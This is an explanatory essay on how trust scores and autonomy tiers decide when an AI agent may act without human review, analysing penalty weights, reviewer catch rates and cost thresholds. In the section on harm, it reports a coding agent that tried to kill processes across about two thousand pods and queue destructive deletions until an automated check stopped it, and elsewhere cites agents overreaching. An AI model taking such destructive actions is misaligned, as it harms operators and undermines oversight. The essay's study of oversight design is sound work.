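# Why a rejected action can count for more than an approved one when deciding how far to trust an AI agent

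## What changes when a person approves or rejects an agent's action?

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that can answer questions and also take actions, such as sending messages, editing files, changing database records or spending money. Its users have to decide which actions a person should review beforehand. The simplest arrangement is an approval gate, a point at which the agent's proposed action waits until a reviewer approves or rejects it. Reviewing every action is slow and tiring, so some developers relax this requirement gradually. Their software keeps a trust score, a number that it updates after each approval or rejection and uses to determine how much the agent may do without review. Each range of scores corresponds to an autonomy tier, a named level of permission. In several of these designs, a rejection lowers the score more than an approval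 raises it. Whether that imbalance is justified depends first on what a rejection records.

*Earned Autonomy*, a blog post in circulation by February 2026, describes the trust system that game developer Ken Schachter built for his AI agents. An agent that answers business email can at first only draft replies. Its owner approves, edits or dismisses each draft, and the agent's trust score changes accordingly. Once she has approved enough drafts, the agent moves up a tier, where it announces that a reply will go out in fifteen minutes and sends it unless she cancels. At the next tier, it sends replies immediately and she reads about them in the next morning's summary. Each agent has a separate score for each kind of task, so the same assistant might sort support tickets alone (a score of 0.91 in Schachter's example) while a person still has to review its letters to publishers (0.67).

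An agent can move from the lowest tier to the highest without getting any better at writing email. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, and treats it as a developer's choice, separate from the agent's abilities. Its five levels are named after the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer), and a very capable agent can be at a low level because it has to consult its user before every step. A trust score turns the developer's choice into a calculation based on past approvals and rejections, so it matters a good deal what those verdicts mean.

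### Rejected, reversed, unchecked

Suppose the assistant attaches a confidential contract to a reply and addresses it to the wrong client. If the reply is still a draft, the owner spots the mistake and dismisses the draft, and nobody outside the company reads the contract. She loses the minute she spent looking and the time it takes to write the reply herself.

If the assistant already had permission to send, she may find the error an hour later and try to reverse it. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system designed for this possibility, using a misdirected email as its running example. The paper argues that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than a proposal for it, so the software should let the agent act, show the outcome and offer an undo. It acknowledges that nobody can unsend an email once some time has passed. For such actions, the system instead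 limits the possible damage beforehand, for instance by letting the agent read mail but not send it.

Sometimes nobody reviews an action. The contract goes out, no one approves or rejects it, and the agent's trust score stays the same. This becomes more common as an agent moves up trust levels. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for running agents inside businesses, has four such levels. At the third, the agent acts and a person spot-checks a sample, so actions outside the sample are neither approved nor rejected. Something similar can happen when the owner has fifteen minutes to cancel a reply before it is sent. Cancelling in time is a rejection, but if she never sees the notification, the reply goes out unchecked, however the log labels it.

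A draft email rejected before it is sent cannot have leaked the contract, but an email that was reversed after sending or never checked may already have leaked it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safeguards for agents built on language models, likewise states that checking after the fact helps with auditing and learning but cannot prevent harm during execution. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from Amazon's cloud business, therefore includes a record of the state before each action, so that an operator has something to restore.

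Approving an action carries a risk even when the reviewer judges the proposal correctly, because the action may have effects beyond what was proposed. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a database update that a safeguard approves and that succeeds, but that also leaves behind a notification nobody approved.

Trust scores tend not to separate these events clearly. In the AWS design, the rate at which operators reject proposed actions limits the agent's safety score. If they reject 30 percent, the score can be no higher than 70 out of 100, even though none of the rejected actions ran. One argument for this limit is that an agent that proposes bad actions under review would carry them out without review. The deduction is then based on a prediction about the agent, not on damage it has done.

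### The verdict and the truth

A reviewer can also be wrong. Setting the verdict against the actual quality of the action gives four cases.

| | The action goes ahead (a reviewer approves it, or nobody has to review it) | A reviewer stops the action |
|---|---|---|
| The action is acceptable | Correct approval | False rejection |
| The action is harmful or unwanted | False approval | Correct rejection |

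A false approval is a harmful or unwanted action that gets through, whether a reviewer passed it or the rules required no review. A false rejection is an acceptable action that somebody stops. Two rates describe how good a reviewer is. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions the reviewer rejects.

People reviewing an agent's actions can miss most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, a single permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts, which fits approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention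 as requests accumulate. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing such prompts with an automated check. The testers also worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so a careful owner may do much better. Even so, the owner would have to catch far more of the dangerous commands before an approval could be taken to mean that the action was acceptable.

In an invented example, the email agent writes 200 drafts, of which 180 are acceptable and 20 are not. An attentive owner catches 15 of the bad drafts and wrongly dismisses 9 of the good ones, so she approves 176, or 88%. A tired owner catches 3 and wrongly dismisses 2, so she approves 195, or 97.5%. In both cases the agent is the same and 90% of its drafts are acceptable. The approval rate, the long-run share of proposals that the reviewer approves, equals the share that are acceptable only if the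 reviewer makes no errors or the errors happen to cancel.

The two errors are usually called "false positive" and "false negative", but sources on this subject use the terms in opposite ways. Schachter uses "false positive" for an agent doing something wrong on its own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, an automated check that reviews the coding agent's actions in place of a person. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the classifier blocks (0.4% in a test on 10,000 real actions), and its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through (17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached). Both usages are correct, because a positive is whatever a test looks for. Schachter's test looks for agents fit to act alone, and the classifier is built to detect dangerous actions.

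"False positive" has opposite meanings in the two texts. In Schachter's post, it means approving a bad action, so "false positives cost more" warns against letting bad actions through. In Anthropic's usage, it means blocking a harmless action, so the same sentence would make such blocks the worse error, although the company reports that the agent typically needs only one retry after a block. "False approval" and "false rejection" avoid the confusion because they name what happened to the action.

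### Being wrong about the agent

Both those errors concern a single action, whereas a trust score is an estimate about the agent. The score can be too high or too low even on a day when every verdict is correct.

The standard vocabulary for this second kind of error comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people rely on machines. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help one reach a goal in an uncertain situation, and distinguish it from reliance, which is behaviour. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Later writers often call the latter "undertrust", which is clearer. As an example of overtrust, they cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who left a malfunctioning navigation system in charge for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. As an example of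 distrust, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. In a system with autonomy tiers, the score partly replaces the owner's attitude, and the tier sets how far the owner relies on the agent.

An agent whose replies are acceptable 98 times out of 100 will eventually send a bad one, so a single bad email does not show that the owner trusted it too much by letting it send alone. A clean record can also mislead. An agent that gets one draft in five wrong has about a 7% chance of producing twelve good ones in a row (0.8 to the twelfth power, if its errors are independent), and a score based on those twelve would be too high. Deducting more for rejections lowers the scores of good and bad agents alike, which makes overtrust rarer and undertrust more common.

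### Schachter's rule

The score in Schachter's system uses Beta counts, a method that Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed for rating strangers who trade online. The software keeps two numbers. Alpha starts at 1 and grows with each good outcome; beta starts at 1 and grows with each bad one. The score is

trust = alpha / (alpha + beta).

The names come from the Beta distribution, a probability curve over all the success rates an agent might have, and the score is the mean of that curve. At the start, (1, 1), the curve is flat because every success rate is equally likely, and the score is 0.5. Without these two starting units, a single approval would give a score of 1. In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give (8, 2) and a score of 0.8, a little below the raw success rate of 0.875. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for agent systems,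 applies Beta counts to a participant's latest 100 operations and makes the participant eligible for promotion when the mean exceeds a threshold such as 0.98.

A ratio says nothing about how much evidence lies behind it. Counts of (9, 1) and (90, 10) both give 0.90, though the first agent has barely been tried. Schachter therefore adds a second number,

uncertainty = 2 / (alpha + beta),

which is 1 at the start, 0.2 for the first of those agents and 0.02 for the second. The two numbers together determine the tier.

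| Tier | Trust | Uncertainty | What the email agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Execute | at least 0.85 | at most 0.15 | Send at once; the owner sees a log |
| Soft-Execute | at least 0.75 | at most 0.25 | Send after 10 to 20 minutes unless the owner cancels |
| Draft | default, and every new agent | | Write drafts for the owner to approve, edit or dismiss |
| Restricted | below 0.60 | below 0.40 | Observe and report, but propose nothing |

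(The post is not quite consistent about the second tier. One passage places a routine letter to a publisher there, and another rules out Soft-Execute for all publisher-facing mail.)

In Schachter's rule, an approval adds 1 to alpha and a rejection adds 2 to beta. The penalty ratio, k, is the weight of one rejection counted in approvals, so here k = 2. Returning to the earlier score after a rejection can still take many more than two approvals, because the score is a ratio. Schachter's weight depends on the verdict. Jøsang and Ismail also allowed some feedback to weigh more, but in their proposal the weight could depend on the value of the transaction, so a large sale that went well would count as much as an equally large one that went badly.

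The choice between the two rules can determine whether an agent acts alone. Suppose the owner has approved fourteen of the email agent's drafts and dismissed one. Equal counting gives (15, 2), so trust is 0.88, uncertainty is 0.12, and the agent may send without asking. Schachter's rule gives (15, 3), so trust is 0.83 and the owner still has a chance to cancel.

Uncertainty has fallen slightly further, to 0.11, a side effect of counting each rejection as two observations. The double weight also makes the counts hard to read. Schachter describes an agent with an alpha of 85 and a beta of 8 as having done a job 85 times "with 8 corrections". But by his own rule, leaving aside his later adjustments, a beta that has risen from 1 to 8 would represent three or four rejections.

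Schachter noticed agents reaching the top tier on drafts that people kept rewriting before they pressed "approve". His software now measures how much of the text changed and counts a heavily rewritten draft against the agent, even if the person approved it. An untouched draft adds the full 1 to alpha, a draft with 16 to 40% of its text altered adds 0.3, and one with more than 70% altered adds 0.5 to beta. The consequences of a mistake affect the trust score and also a separate check on each action. This check multiplies the action's stakes by (1 − trust) and by uncertainty, and sends the action to the owner if the product is too large, whatever the agent's tier.

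Schachter gives two reasons for counting a rejection twice as much as an approval. The first is that an agent does much more harm by acting wrongly on its own than by being held back unnecessarily. Few people would dispute this if the agent leaked a contract. But the deduction usually follows a dismissed draft, and Schachter himself says that while a person approves everything, an agent's error can produce nothing worse than a bad draft. The serious harm would come later, once the agent acts without approval, and the dismissal may or may not predict it.

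His other reason is that the weighting resembles human trust, which he describes as slow to build and quick to erode. That could be true of people without being a good policy for software. It is also in slight tension with his earlier remark in the post that a single mistake does not erase months of reliability. Neither reason, as stated, explains why the weight should be 2 rather than 5 or 20.

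## What do the two errors cost, and how reliable must an agent be to act alone?

Schachter's first reason for the heavier penalty was that an agent does more harm by acting wrongly than by being held back. If we know how much more harm, we can work out how reliable an agent must be before it acts alone.

Let q be the chance that a proposed action is acceptable. Count the cost of a false rejection as 1 and the cost of a false approval as R. If the action runs, it is harmful with probability 1 − q, so the average cost over many such actions is (1 − q) × R. If somebody blocks it, the block is a mistake with probability q, so the average cost is q. Letting the action run is cheaper when

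(1 − q) × R < q, which is the same as q > R / (R + 1).

With R = 2, the action should run if it is more than 66.7% likely to be acceptable. The threshold rises to 83.3% with R = 5 and 98.0% with R = 50. If a trust score is a fair estimate of q, Schachter's cut-off of 0.85 for sending email without asking corresponds to an R of about 5.7, and SAFEFLOW's cut-off of 0.98 corresponds to an R of 49.

The rule comes from cost-sensitive classification, the study of how to sort cases when some mistakes are worse than others. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) recommends choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) describes the same reasoning in psychophysics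 from the 1960s and in the design of smoke alarms, which engineers make sensitive enough to go off for burnt toast because missing a fire is much worse than a false alarm.

The card example also shows why one threshold rarely suits every action. In Elkan's version, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. These figures imply (the arithmetic is not Elkan's) that the bank should approve a $100 payment if it is at least 84.5% likely to be legitimate, but a $5,000 payment only if it is at least 97.7% likely to be. An agent that is right nine times in ten would therefore be reliable enough to approve the small payment but not the large one.

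### Getting R right

Measuring costs from different starting points is an easy way to get R wrong. Elkan's example is a well-known set of loan data with a cost table that assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to a correct decision. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same money afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Suppose it lends to one good customer and one bad one, and refuses one of each. It gains 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, so it is down 4. If it had made four good loans instead, it would be up 4. The true difference is 8, but the difference calculated from the table is 6.

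This mistake does not change the threshold for a single loan, which is 83.3% with either method of accounting because it depends only on how much better or worse lending is than refusing for each kind of customer. But the totals are wrong, and an owner needs them to decide whether an agent is worth using.

The email case has the same structure as the loan case. If the owner dismisses a draft, she has to write the reply herself, whether the draft was good or bad. Suppose writing it costs her 1 and sending a bad draft costs her 50. Then R is 49 rather than 50, because dismissing the bad draft would also have cost her 1.

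### Review instead of blocking

At an approval gate, though, the alternative to letting the agent act is usually to ask someone. A review costs time whatever the verdict, and it prevents only the harm that the reviewer notices. Call the cost of one review c, the cost of a harmful action h, and the reviewer's catch rate d. Ignoring false alarms, an agent acting alone costs (1 − q) × h per action, while a reviewed agent costs c + (1 − q) × (1 − d) × h. Autonomy is cheaper when

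(1 − q) × d × h < c.

The left side is the average harm that a review prevents. With h = 50 and c = 1, the answer depends heavily on the reviewer.

| Catch rate | Autonomy is cheaper if the share of bad actions is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% |
| 89% | 2.2% |
| 13.6% | 14.7% |
| 5% | 40.0% |

Anthropic's paid testers had the two lowest catch rates, one overall and the other after fifty or more prompts. The company's automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

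Taken at face value, the table implies that an agent with a poor enough reviewer could act alone even if one in seven of its actions did serious harm. This is because such a review is hardly worth having, not because the agent is reliable. The invented email agent from earlier, which gets 10% of its drafts wrong, illustrates this. Its attentive owner caught 15 of the 20 bad drafts, and the tired owner caught only 3. Suppose that writing a reply from scratch costs 3, and that the owner makes no harmful mistakes when she does it. The average cost per reply, including replacements for dismissed drafts, is then as follows.

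| | Attentive owner | Tired owner |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends alone | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| The owner reviews every draft | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| The owner writes every reply | 3.0 | 3.0 |

For the tired owner, letting the agent act alone is slightly better than reviewing its drafts. But writing her own email would be better than either, and reviewing drafts when she is awake would be better still. A comparison that leaves out these options can make a bad agent look ready to act alone.

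*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who has the same three options and picks whichever suits them best. Checking is worthwhile for this worker only if the AI's error rate, multiplied by the chance of spotting an error and the gain from correcting it, exceeds the effort of checking. A worker who hands over the task and is bad enough at spotting errors will not check at all, even without laziness or bias. A better AI can make results worse, because poor checkers may hand over work they would previously have done themselves. In the model, the employer usually loses more from a failure than the worker does, so a choice that is sensible for the worker can be bad for the employer.

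Huang and colleagues also show a way to estimate a catch rate from ordinary records, using data on clinicians diagnosing patients with and without an AI's help. Working alone, one clinician matched the experts on all fourteen possible findings in 44.7% of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI did so in 39.5%, in about a third less time. Under the model, this implies that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. But that estimate depends on a difference of one case, since the clinician with the AI matched the experts in fifteen cases and the AI alone in fourteen. They offer this as an illustration of their method and do not claim that it confirms the model.

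Other cost formulas for agents leave out the reviewer's mistakes. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026), a framework for auditing agents before a company deploys them, adds up a small cost for each decision the agent makes alone, a larger one for each decision it passes to a person, and a penalty for each error it makes alone. It includes no penalty for an error that a person lets through, which amounts to assuming the top row of the catch-rate table, the row most favorable to review.

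The inequality also implies that the owner should review every action of a certain kind if reviewing one is worthwhile, and none otherwise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, reaches the same conclusion but makes an exception for errors that spread. If the email agent gives one customer the wrong delivery date and then copies that date into its next thirty replies, the harm grows faster than the number of unreviewed drafts. Reviewing some drafts can then be worthwhile even though no single draft seems worth checking.

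### Turan's prices

In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), independent researcher Emre Turan tested a guard for a coding agent. The guard is software that scores the risk of each proposed action from 0 to 100, then either lets the action run or escalates it to a person. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand and set an explicit cost for each outcome.

| Turan's label | The guard lets it run | The guard escalates it |
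|---|---|---|
| Safe (42 actions) | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval (52 actions) | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked (31 actions) | 50 | 1 |

Turan then tried different cut-offs on the risk score and calculated the average cost of each. The policy with the lowest average cost escalated almost everything, because the guard could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly every safe one. When a stronger AI model did the scoring, the guard could let a small fraction of the actions through.

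This result depends heavily on the penalty ratio of 50, which Turan openly chose rather than measured. With a lower ratio, escalating everything would no longer give the lowest total penalty. The choice of actions probably matters just as much. Turan deliberately picked hard ones, including disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look alarming, and labelled two-thirds of them as dangerous to some degree.

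Whether it is better to escalate every action or let every action run depends on the mix of actions. Arithmetic on Turan's table puts the cost of escalating all 125 actions at 73 and the cost of letting them all run at 1,810. Letting them all run would still cost 415 if the cost of running an action that should be blocked were cut from 50 to 5. But on a hypothetical day when 96% of actions are safe, 3% need approval and 1% should be blocked, letting everything run costs 0.65 per action at Turan's original costs, and escalating everything costs 0.97. So even a cost of 50 does not justify reviewing everything if harmful actions are rare enough.

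The table penalizes reviewing a safe action but not reviewing one that needs approval, even though both take the same amount of a person's time. This makes the totals for heavy review too low. As with the loans, it does not affect the choice for a single action, provided that letting an unapproved action run really is 5 worse than reviewing it. The penalties also assume that the reviewer stops every harmful action that the guard escalates. When Turan replaced this reviewer with a simulated one who gets tired, escalating everything was no longer the safest policy.

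### What makes a wrong action expensive

The value of h depends on the action. Anthropic graded the harm in its coding agent's sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a live database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. Harm with a higher score is harder to undo and reaches further. In one incident inside the company, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of programs running on shared machines) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors, but the automated check stopped it.

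At such stakes, even a poor reviewer can be worth the time. If h is 5,000 rather than 50, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad actions is worth the time once more than about 0.15% of actions are bad. Consistent with this, Anthropic made the automated check the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Irreversibility makes the two errors unequal, because the owner can send a wrongly dismissed draft tomorrow but cannot unsend a leaked contract. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says an agent should ask a person if its chance of success is too low, if the action would exceed its spending limit, or if the action is irreversible. The third condition applies however reliable the agent is, as if R were infinite. The guide lists sending emails among its irreversible actions, so an agent that followed the rule would always need approval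 to send one, even to confirm a lunch. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by impact as well as reversibility, which would let the agent confirm the lunch without approval. It warns that categories that are too coarse block safe actions, while very fine ones are a burden to maintain.

*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) supports a version of a stronger claim, that an irreversible loss creates an asymmetry even when the stakes on both sides are equal. In Chen's model, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses between a small sure gain and a bet with a higher average gain, and the game ends if the decision-maker's total reaches zero. Losing 10 counts exactly as much as winning 10, and each future step counts 0.95 times as much as the one before. Chen calculates the best strategy and compares how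 much a lost bet worsens the decision-maker's prospects with how much a won bet improves them.

Far from ruin, with a win and a loss of equal size, the ratio is 1.55 if the bet succeeds 55% of the time, 2.14 at 65%, and 4.34 at 80%. A loss moves the bettor closer to zero, where all further gains stop, while a win adds to a margin that is already comfortable. The model also penalizes reaching zero, but the size of the penalty does not change these ratios.

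This is only weak support for a penalty ratio for agents. When things are generally improving, Chen's decision-maker plays safe only where a single lost bet could mean ruin. Further from ruin, the best policy is to take the bet, even though the ratio is still above 1. In all 69 settings Chen tried where both options lose on average, the best policy next to ruin was instead to gamble. The model also has only one dimension and assumes the decision-maker knows the odds.

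In Chen's model, "irreversible" means that the game ends. After the assistant emails a contract to the wrong client, the owner still opens for business the next day. The mistake is serious because it is hard to repair, and h already includes that. Chen's extra asymmetry would apply to her only if a leak, or a series of them, could close the company.

The client whose contract leaked also bears some of the harm but has no say in how much the agent may do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats this as a market failure particular to systems that act, because outsiders bear some of the harm from giving a system authority to act. If the owner counts only her own losses, her h is too small and she will let the agent act alone too soon.

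### What a wrong rejection costs

False rejections seem to do little harm in most of these examples, partly because the examples involve email. The owner rewrites a reply, or the client waits until the afternoon. But waiting can also do irreversible harm, as when a bid misses its deadline. For some agents, acting is the cautious choice, such as an agent that can freeze a bank card when it detects signs of theft. Freezing the card by mistake is an inconvenience, while leaving a stolen card active may cost thousands. If a wrong freeze is a fifth as harmful as a missed one, R is 0.2, and the agent should freeze the card whenever theft is more than 16.7% likely. A rule that always treats the wrong action as the worse error would set that threshold too high.

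Review also takes up the reviewer's attention. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) points out that someone who rechecks a reliable piece of code has less time for a fragile one, so c should include whatever the reviewer would otherwise have caught elsewhere. However, *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that a well-timed question can stop an agent from spending a long time on the wrong task, which counts in favour of review even when no harmful action is expected.

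Anthropic reports that business customers who use the automated check submit about 25% more code changes than those who do not. That gives some idea of how much constant interruption might reduce output, but these customers chose to turn the check on and may have been more productive anyway.

For most agents, nobody knows what numbers to put into any of these formulas. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that no one has measured the harm per unreviewed action or the rate at which errors spread, and it includes an exercise in which students log an agent's actions for a week to estimate them. A week may be too short, because an agent that does harm once in a hundred actions has about a 13% chance of completing 200 without an incident. A student who logged those 200 actions would estimate the expected harm as zero.

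## Does the cost belong in the trust score or in the threshold?

Suppose 90% of the email agent's drafts are acceptable. If its owner knows nothing else about the next draft, the chance that it is acceptable is 90%, whether it confirms a lunch or has a contract attached. A mistake with the contract is no more likely but would do far more harm, so she has good reason to want more certainty before she lets the agent send that email.

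The main objection to Schachter's rule is that it includes the cost of errors in the trust score. He uses the score to estimate how often the agent gets things right, yet he counts a rejection double because of that cost. On the standard view in decision theory, the estimate should depend only on the evidence. Costs matter afterwards, when the owner decides how high the estimate must be before the agent acts alone, and the cost-based threshold R / (R + 1) already accounts for them.

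### Cautious behaviour and accurate beliefs

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. Error management theory holds that if one kind of mistake was much more harmful than the other over evolutionary history, natural selection favoured a bias towards the less harmful one. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) gives the example of an animal that has to tell snakes from sticks. There are nine sticks for every snake. Moving away from a stick wastes 1 unit of effort, while letting a snake come too close does harm equal to as much as 50 units. If the harm is 50 units, the animal does best to move away even when a stick is five times as likely as a snake to produce what it sees. Because sticks are also nine times as common, the chance of a snake is then only about 2%.

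McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, agree that moving away is right, but point out that it requires no mistaken belief. An animal could correctly estimate the chance of a snake at 2% and still move. They distinguish a behavioural bias, which means making one type of error more often than the other, from a cognitive bias, which means holding beliefs that differ systematically from those given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. In their running example, the actor George Clooney is in a singles bar and knows that 2% of women would welcome his advances. He minds a missed opportunity so much more than a slap that a 1% chance is enough for him to try. He may look deluded, because he will approach every woman he meets and get slapped 98% of the time, but his beliefs are accurate.

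In their model, if the worse error costs z times as much as the other, a person should guard against it once its chance exceeds 1 / (1 + z). (This leaves out a term for people who choose somewhat at random.) This is the earlier cost-based threshold, stated as a limit on the chance that a draft is bad. The limit falls fastest when the costs are nearly equal. It drops from 50% to 33% as the cost ratio rises from 1 to 2, but only from 4.8% to 2.0% as the ratio rises from 20 to 50.

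*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) describes an experiment in which a small difference in costs greatly changed behaviour. The 670 participants guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue. Blue was twice as likely, and each participant received a private clue that was right 60% of the time. Participants guessed red 16.9% of the time when both mistakes cost 6 Swiss francs, and 58.8% of the time when wrongly guessing blue cost 12 francs instead.

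The odds and the clues were the same in both conditions. By Bayes' rule, a red clue made red 43% likely. Guessing red is justified only above 50% if both mistakes cost the same, but above 33% if wrongly guessing blue costs twice as much as wrongly guessing red. A participant with accurate beliefs should therefore have switched from always guessing blue to following her clue. The experiment did not measure beliefs, so some participants may also have changed their minds about the odds, but the result can be explained without that. Efferson and colleagues also tried to induce a cognitive bias by describing the payoffs for red as rewards and punishments. This had no detectable effect, though they accept that the wording may have failed to trigger a bias that people do have.

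Error management theory offers a partial answer. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true, so an animal that moves away from a possible snake "believes" in the snake. Under that definition, much of the theory is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, as McKay and Efferson say. But the theory also includes a bolder claim, that distorted beliefs can themselves be useful, and some of its evidence concerns judgments. For instance, listeners judge a sound that is getting louder to be closer than one that is fading at the same distance. Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in Social Judgment*, argue that natural selection favors judgments that solve a problem, whether or not they are true. They expect adaptive biases wherever there is uncertainty, the problem has repeatedly affected survival and reproduction, and one error is more harmful than the other.

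McKay and Efferson think these conditions are not enough. Someone who correctly estimated when an approaching object would arrive, and moved early to be safe, would do at least as well as someone who expected it too soon. Expecting it too soon is an advantage only if something prevents accurate estimates, for example if the necessary brain circuitry would use too much energy. Some error is then unavoidable, and expecting the object too early is better than expecting it too late. Haselton and Buss had mentioned limits on processing and "material constraints" in a footnote, but not as a condition for bias. Johnson and colleagues, including Haselton, later stated that biases can be adaptive given such constraints. The theory remains disputed even in psychology, where Anneli Jefferson argues that it poorly fits the data on unrealistic optimism.

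The constraint matters for trust scores because software has few of the limits that a brain has. With little computation, a program can store the numbers of approvals and rejections, estimate the agent's reliability from them, and apply a different threshold to every action. Any good reason to distort the score must therefore involve information the program lacks, such as how many bad drafts the owner approved by mistake.

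### Converting a weight into a threshold

In practice, doubling the weight of rejections may do less damage than the objection suggests, because a heavier rejection can have the same effect as a higher threshold. Let p be the approval rate and k the penalty ratio. Out of N proposals, the reviewer approves pN and rejects (1 − p)N, so alpha grows by pN and beta by k(1 − p)N. Once N is large enough for the two starting units not to matter, the score settles at

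p / (p + k(1 − p)).

With k = 2, an agent whose owner approves 90% of its drafts ends up with a score of 0.82. Now let c stand for the score that the agent needs in order to act alone (no longer for the cost of a review). The agent passes when

p > kc / (1 − c + kc).

For Schachter's top tier, k is 2 and c is 0.85, which gives 91.9%. He could have let the same agents through in the long run by counting approvals and rejections equally and setting the cut-off at 0.919.

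The relation is simpler when expressed as odds, the number of approvals per rejection. The agent's odds must exceed k × c / (1 − c), so doubling k doubles the odds it needs. At Schachter's cut-off of 0.85, the double penalty raises the R for which his top tier is suitable from 5.7 to 11.3, if the reviewer makes no errors.

The table applies the formula to his tiers and to three invented rules. It ignores the partial credit he gives for edited drafts.

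| Rule | k | Cut-off c | Approval rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schachter, Auto-Execute | 2 | 0.85 | 91.9% |
| Schachter, Soft-Execute | 2 | 0.75 | 85.7% |
| Schachter, to stay out of Restricted | 2 | 0.60 | 75.0% |
| Equal weights, high cut-off | 1 | 0.98 | 98.0% |
| Heavy penalty, low cut-off | 5 | 0.50 | 83.3% |
| Very heavy penalty, low cut-off | 50 | 0.50 | 98.0% |

The penalty ratio alone is therefore a poor measure of how strict a system is. The rule that counts a rejection five times is more lenient than Schachter's, and the rule with no extra penalty is stricter than both.

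With c = 0.5, the formula reduces to k / (k + 1), which is the cost-based threshold with k in place of R. An owner can therefore set k to her cost ratio R and let the agent act once its score exceeds one half, or she can count verdicts equally and use the threshold R / (R + 1). Both methods lead to the same decisions, except that the starting units can make them disagree about an agent with a short record. For any k, an agent with a higher approval rate also has a higher long-run score, so changing k doesn't change how agents rank in the long run.

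### Where the equivalence fails

The two methods match only if the same threshold is right for every action the score governs. Suppose the owner has correctly approved 95 of the email agent's drafts and correctly rejected 5, and R is 2 for confirming a lunch and 50 for sending a contract. To act without asking, the agent needs to be right 66.7% of the time for the lunch and 98.0% for the contract. It has been right 95% of the time, so it should confirm the lunch and ask about the contract.

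A weighted score with a fixed cut-off of 0.5 cannot produce that result. With k = 2 the score is about 0.90, and both emails go out. With k = 50 it is about 0.28, and the agent has to ask permission for both, even the one about lunch. The owner could set a different cut-off for each email, but then the cut-off would already account for the costs and she would no longer need the weight.

It helps that Schachter scores each kind of task separately, but he uses the same weight in every score. He notes that a quick reply to a returning publisher and a first reply to a new prospect carry different risks, although both are publisher emails. His system therefore multiplies an action's stakes by 1.5 if the email goes outside the company, by 1.3 if the agent has never done anything of the kind, and by 1.2 if a deadline is less than an hour away.

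These stakes then go into the separate check on each action, stakes × (1 − trust) × uncertainty, so the cost of errors enters the calculation twice. Schachter describes (1 − trust) as how likely the agent is to get the action wrong. For an agent with a long record and a 95% approval rate, counting approvals and rejections equally would make this about 0.05, while his double penalty for rejections makes it about 0.095. The penalty also lowers uncertainty slightly, so the product is about 1.8 times as large as with equal counting. An action whose stakes the owner rates at 0.5 therefore gets the scrutiny she intended for one rated 0.9. The cost arguably enters a third time, because the agent must also pass the tier's cut-off.

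The size of this extra scrutiny depends on the agent in an odd way. By the same arithmetic, the double penalty raises the product by 92% for an agent with a 98% approval rate, but by only 18% for one with a 70% rate. At 50% it lowers the product by 11%. (The system would already have placed that last agent in the Restricted tier.)

The explanation is in the uncertainty term, which Schachter takes from subjective logic, Audun Jøsang's method for separating disbelief in something from a lack of evidence about it. In that method, alpha + beta − 2 is the number of observations so far. A double-weighted rejection therefore counts as two observations, and the system's apparent certainty rises as the owner rejects more drafts.

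This false certainty can affect a new agent after only two drafts. If the owner dismisses both, the counts go from (1, 1) to (1, 5), trust falls to 0.17 and uncertainty to 0.33. The agent then drops into the Restricted tier, which Schachter describes as having "seen enough to know there's a problem". If approvals and dismissals counted equally, it would take four dismissals to get there. Two bad drafts are weak evidence of a serious problem, since an agent whose drafts are acceptable 80% of the time has a 4% chance of starting with two bad ones. Calculating uncertainty from the actual number of verdicts would fix this, even if the trust score kept its double penalty.

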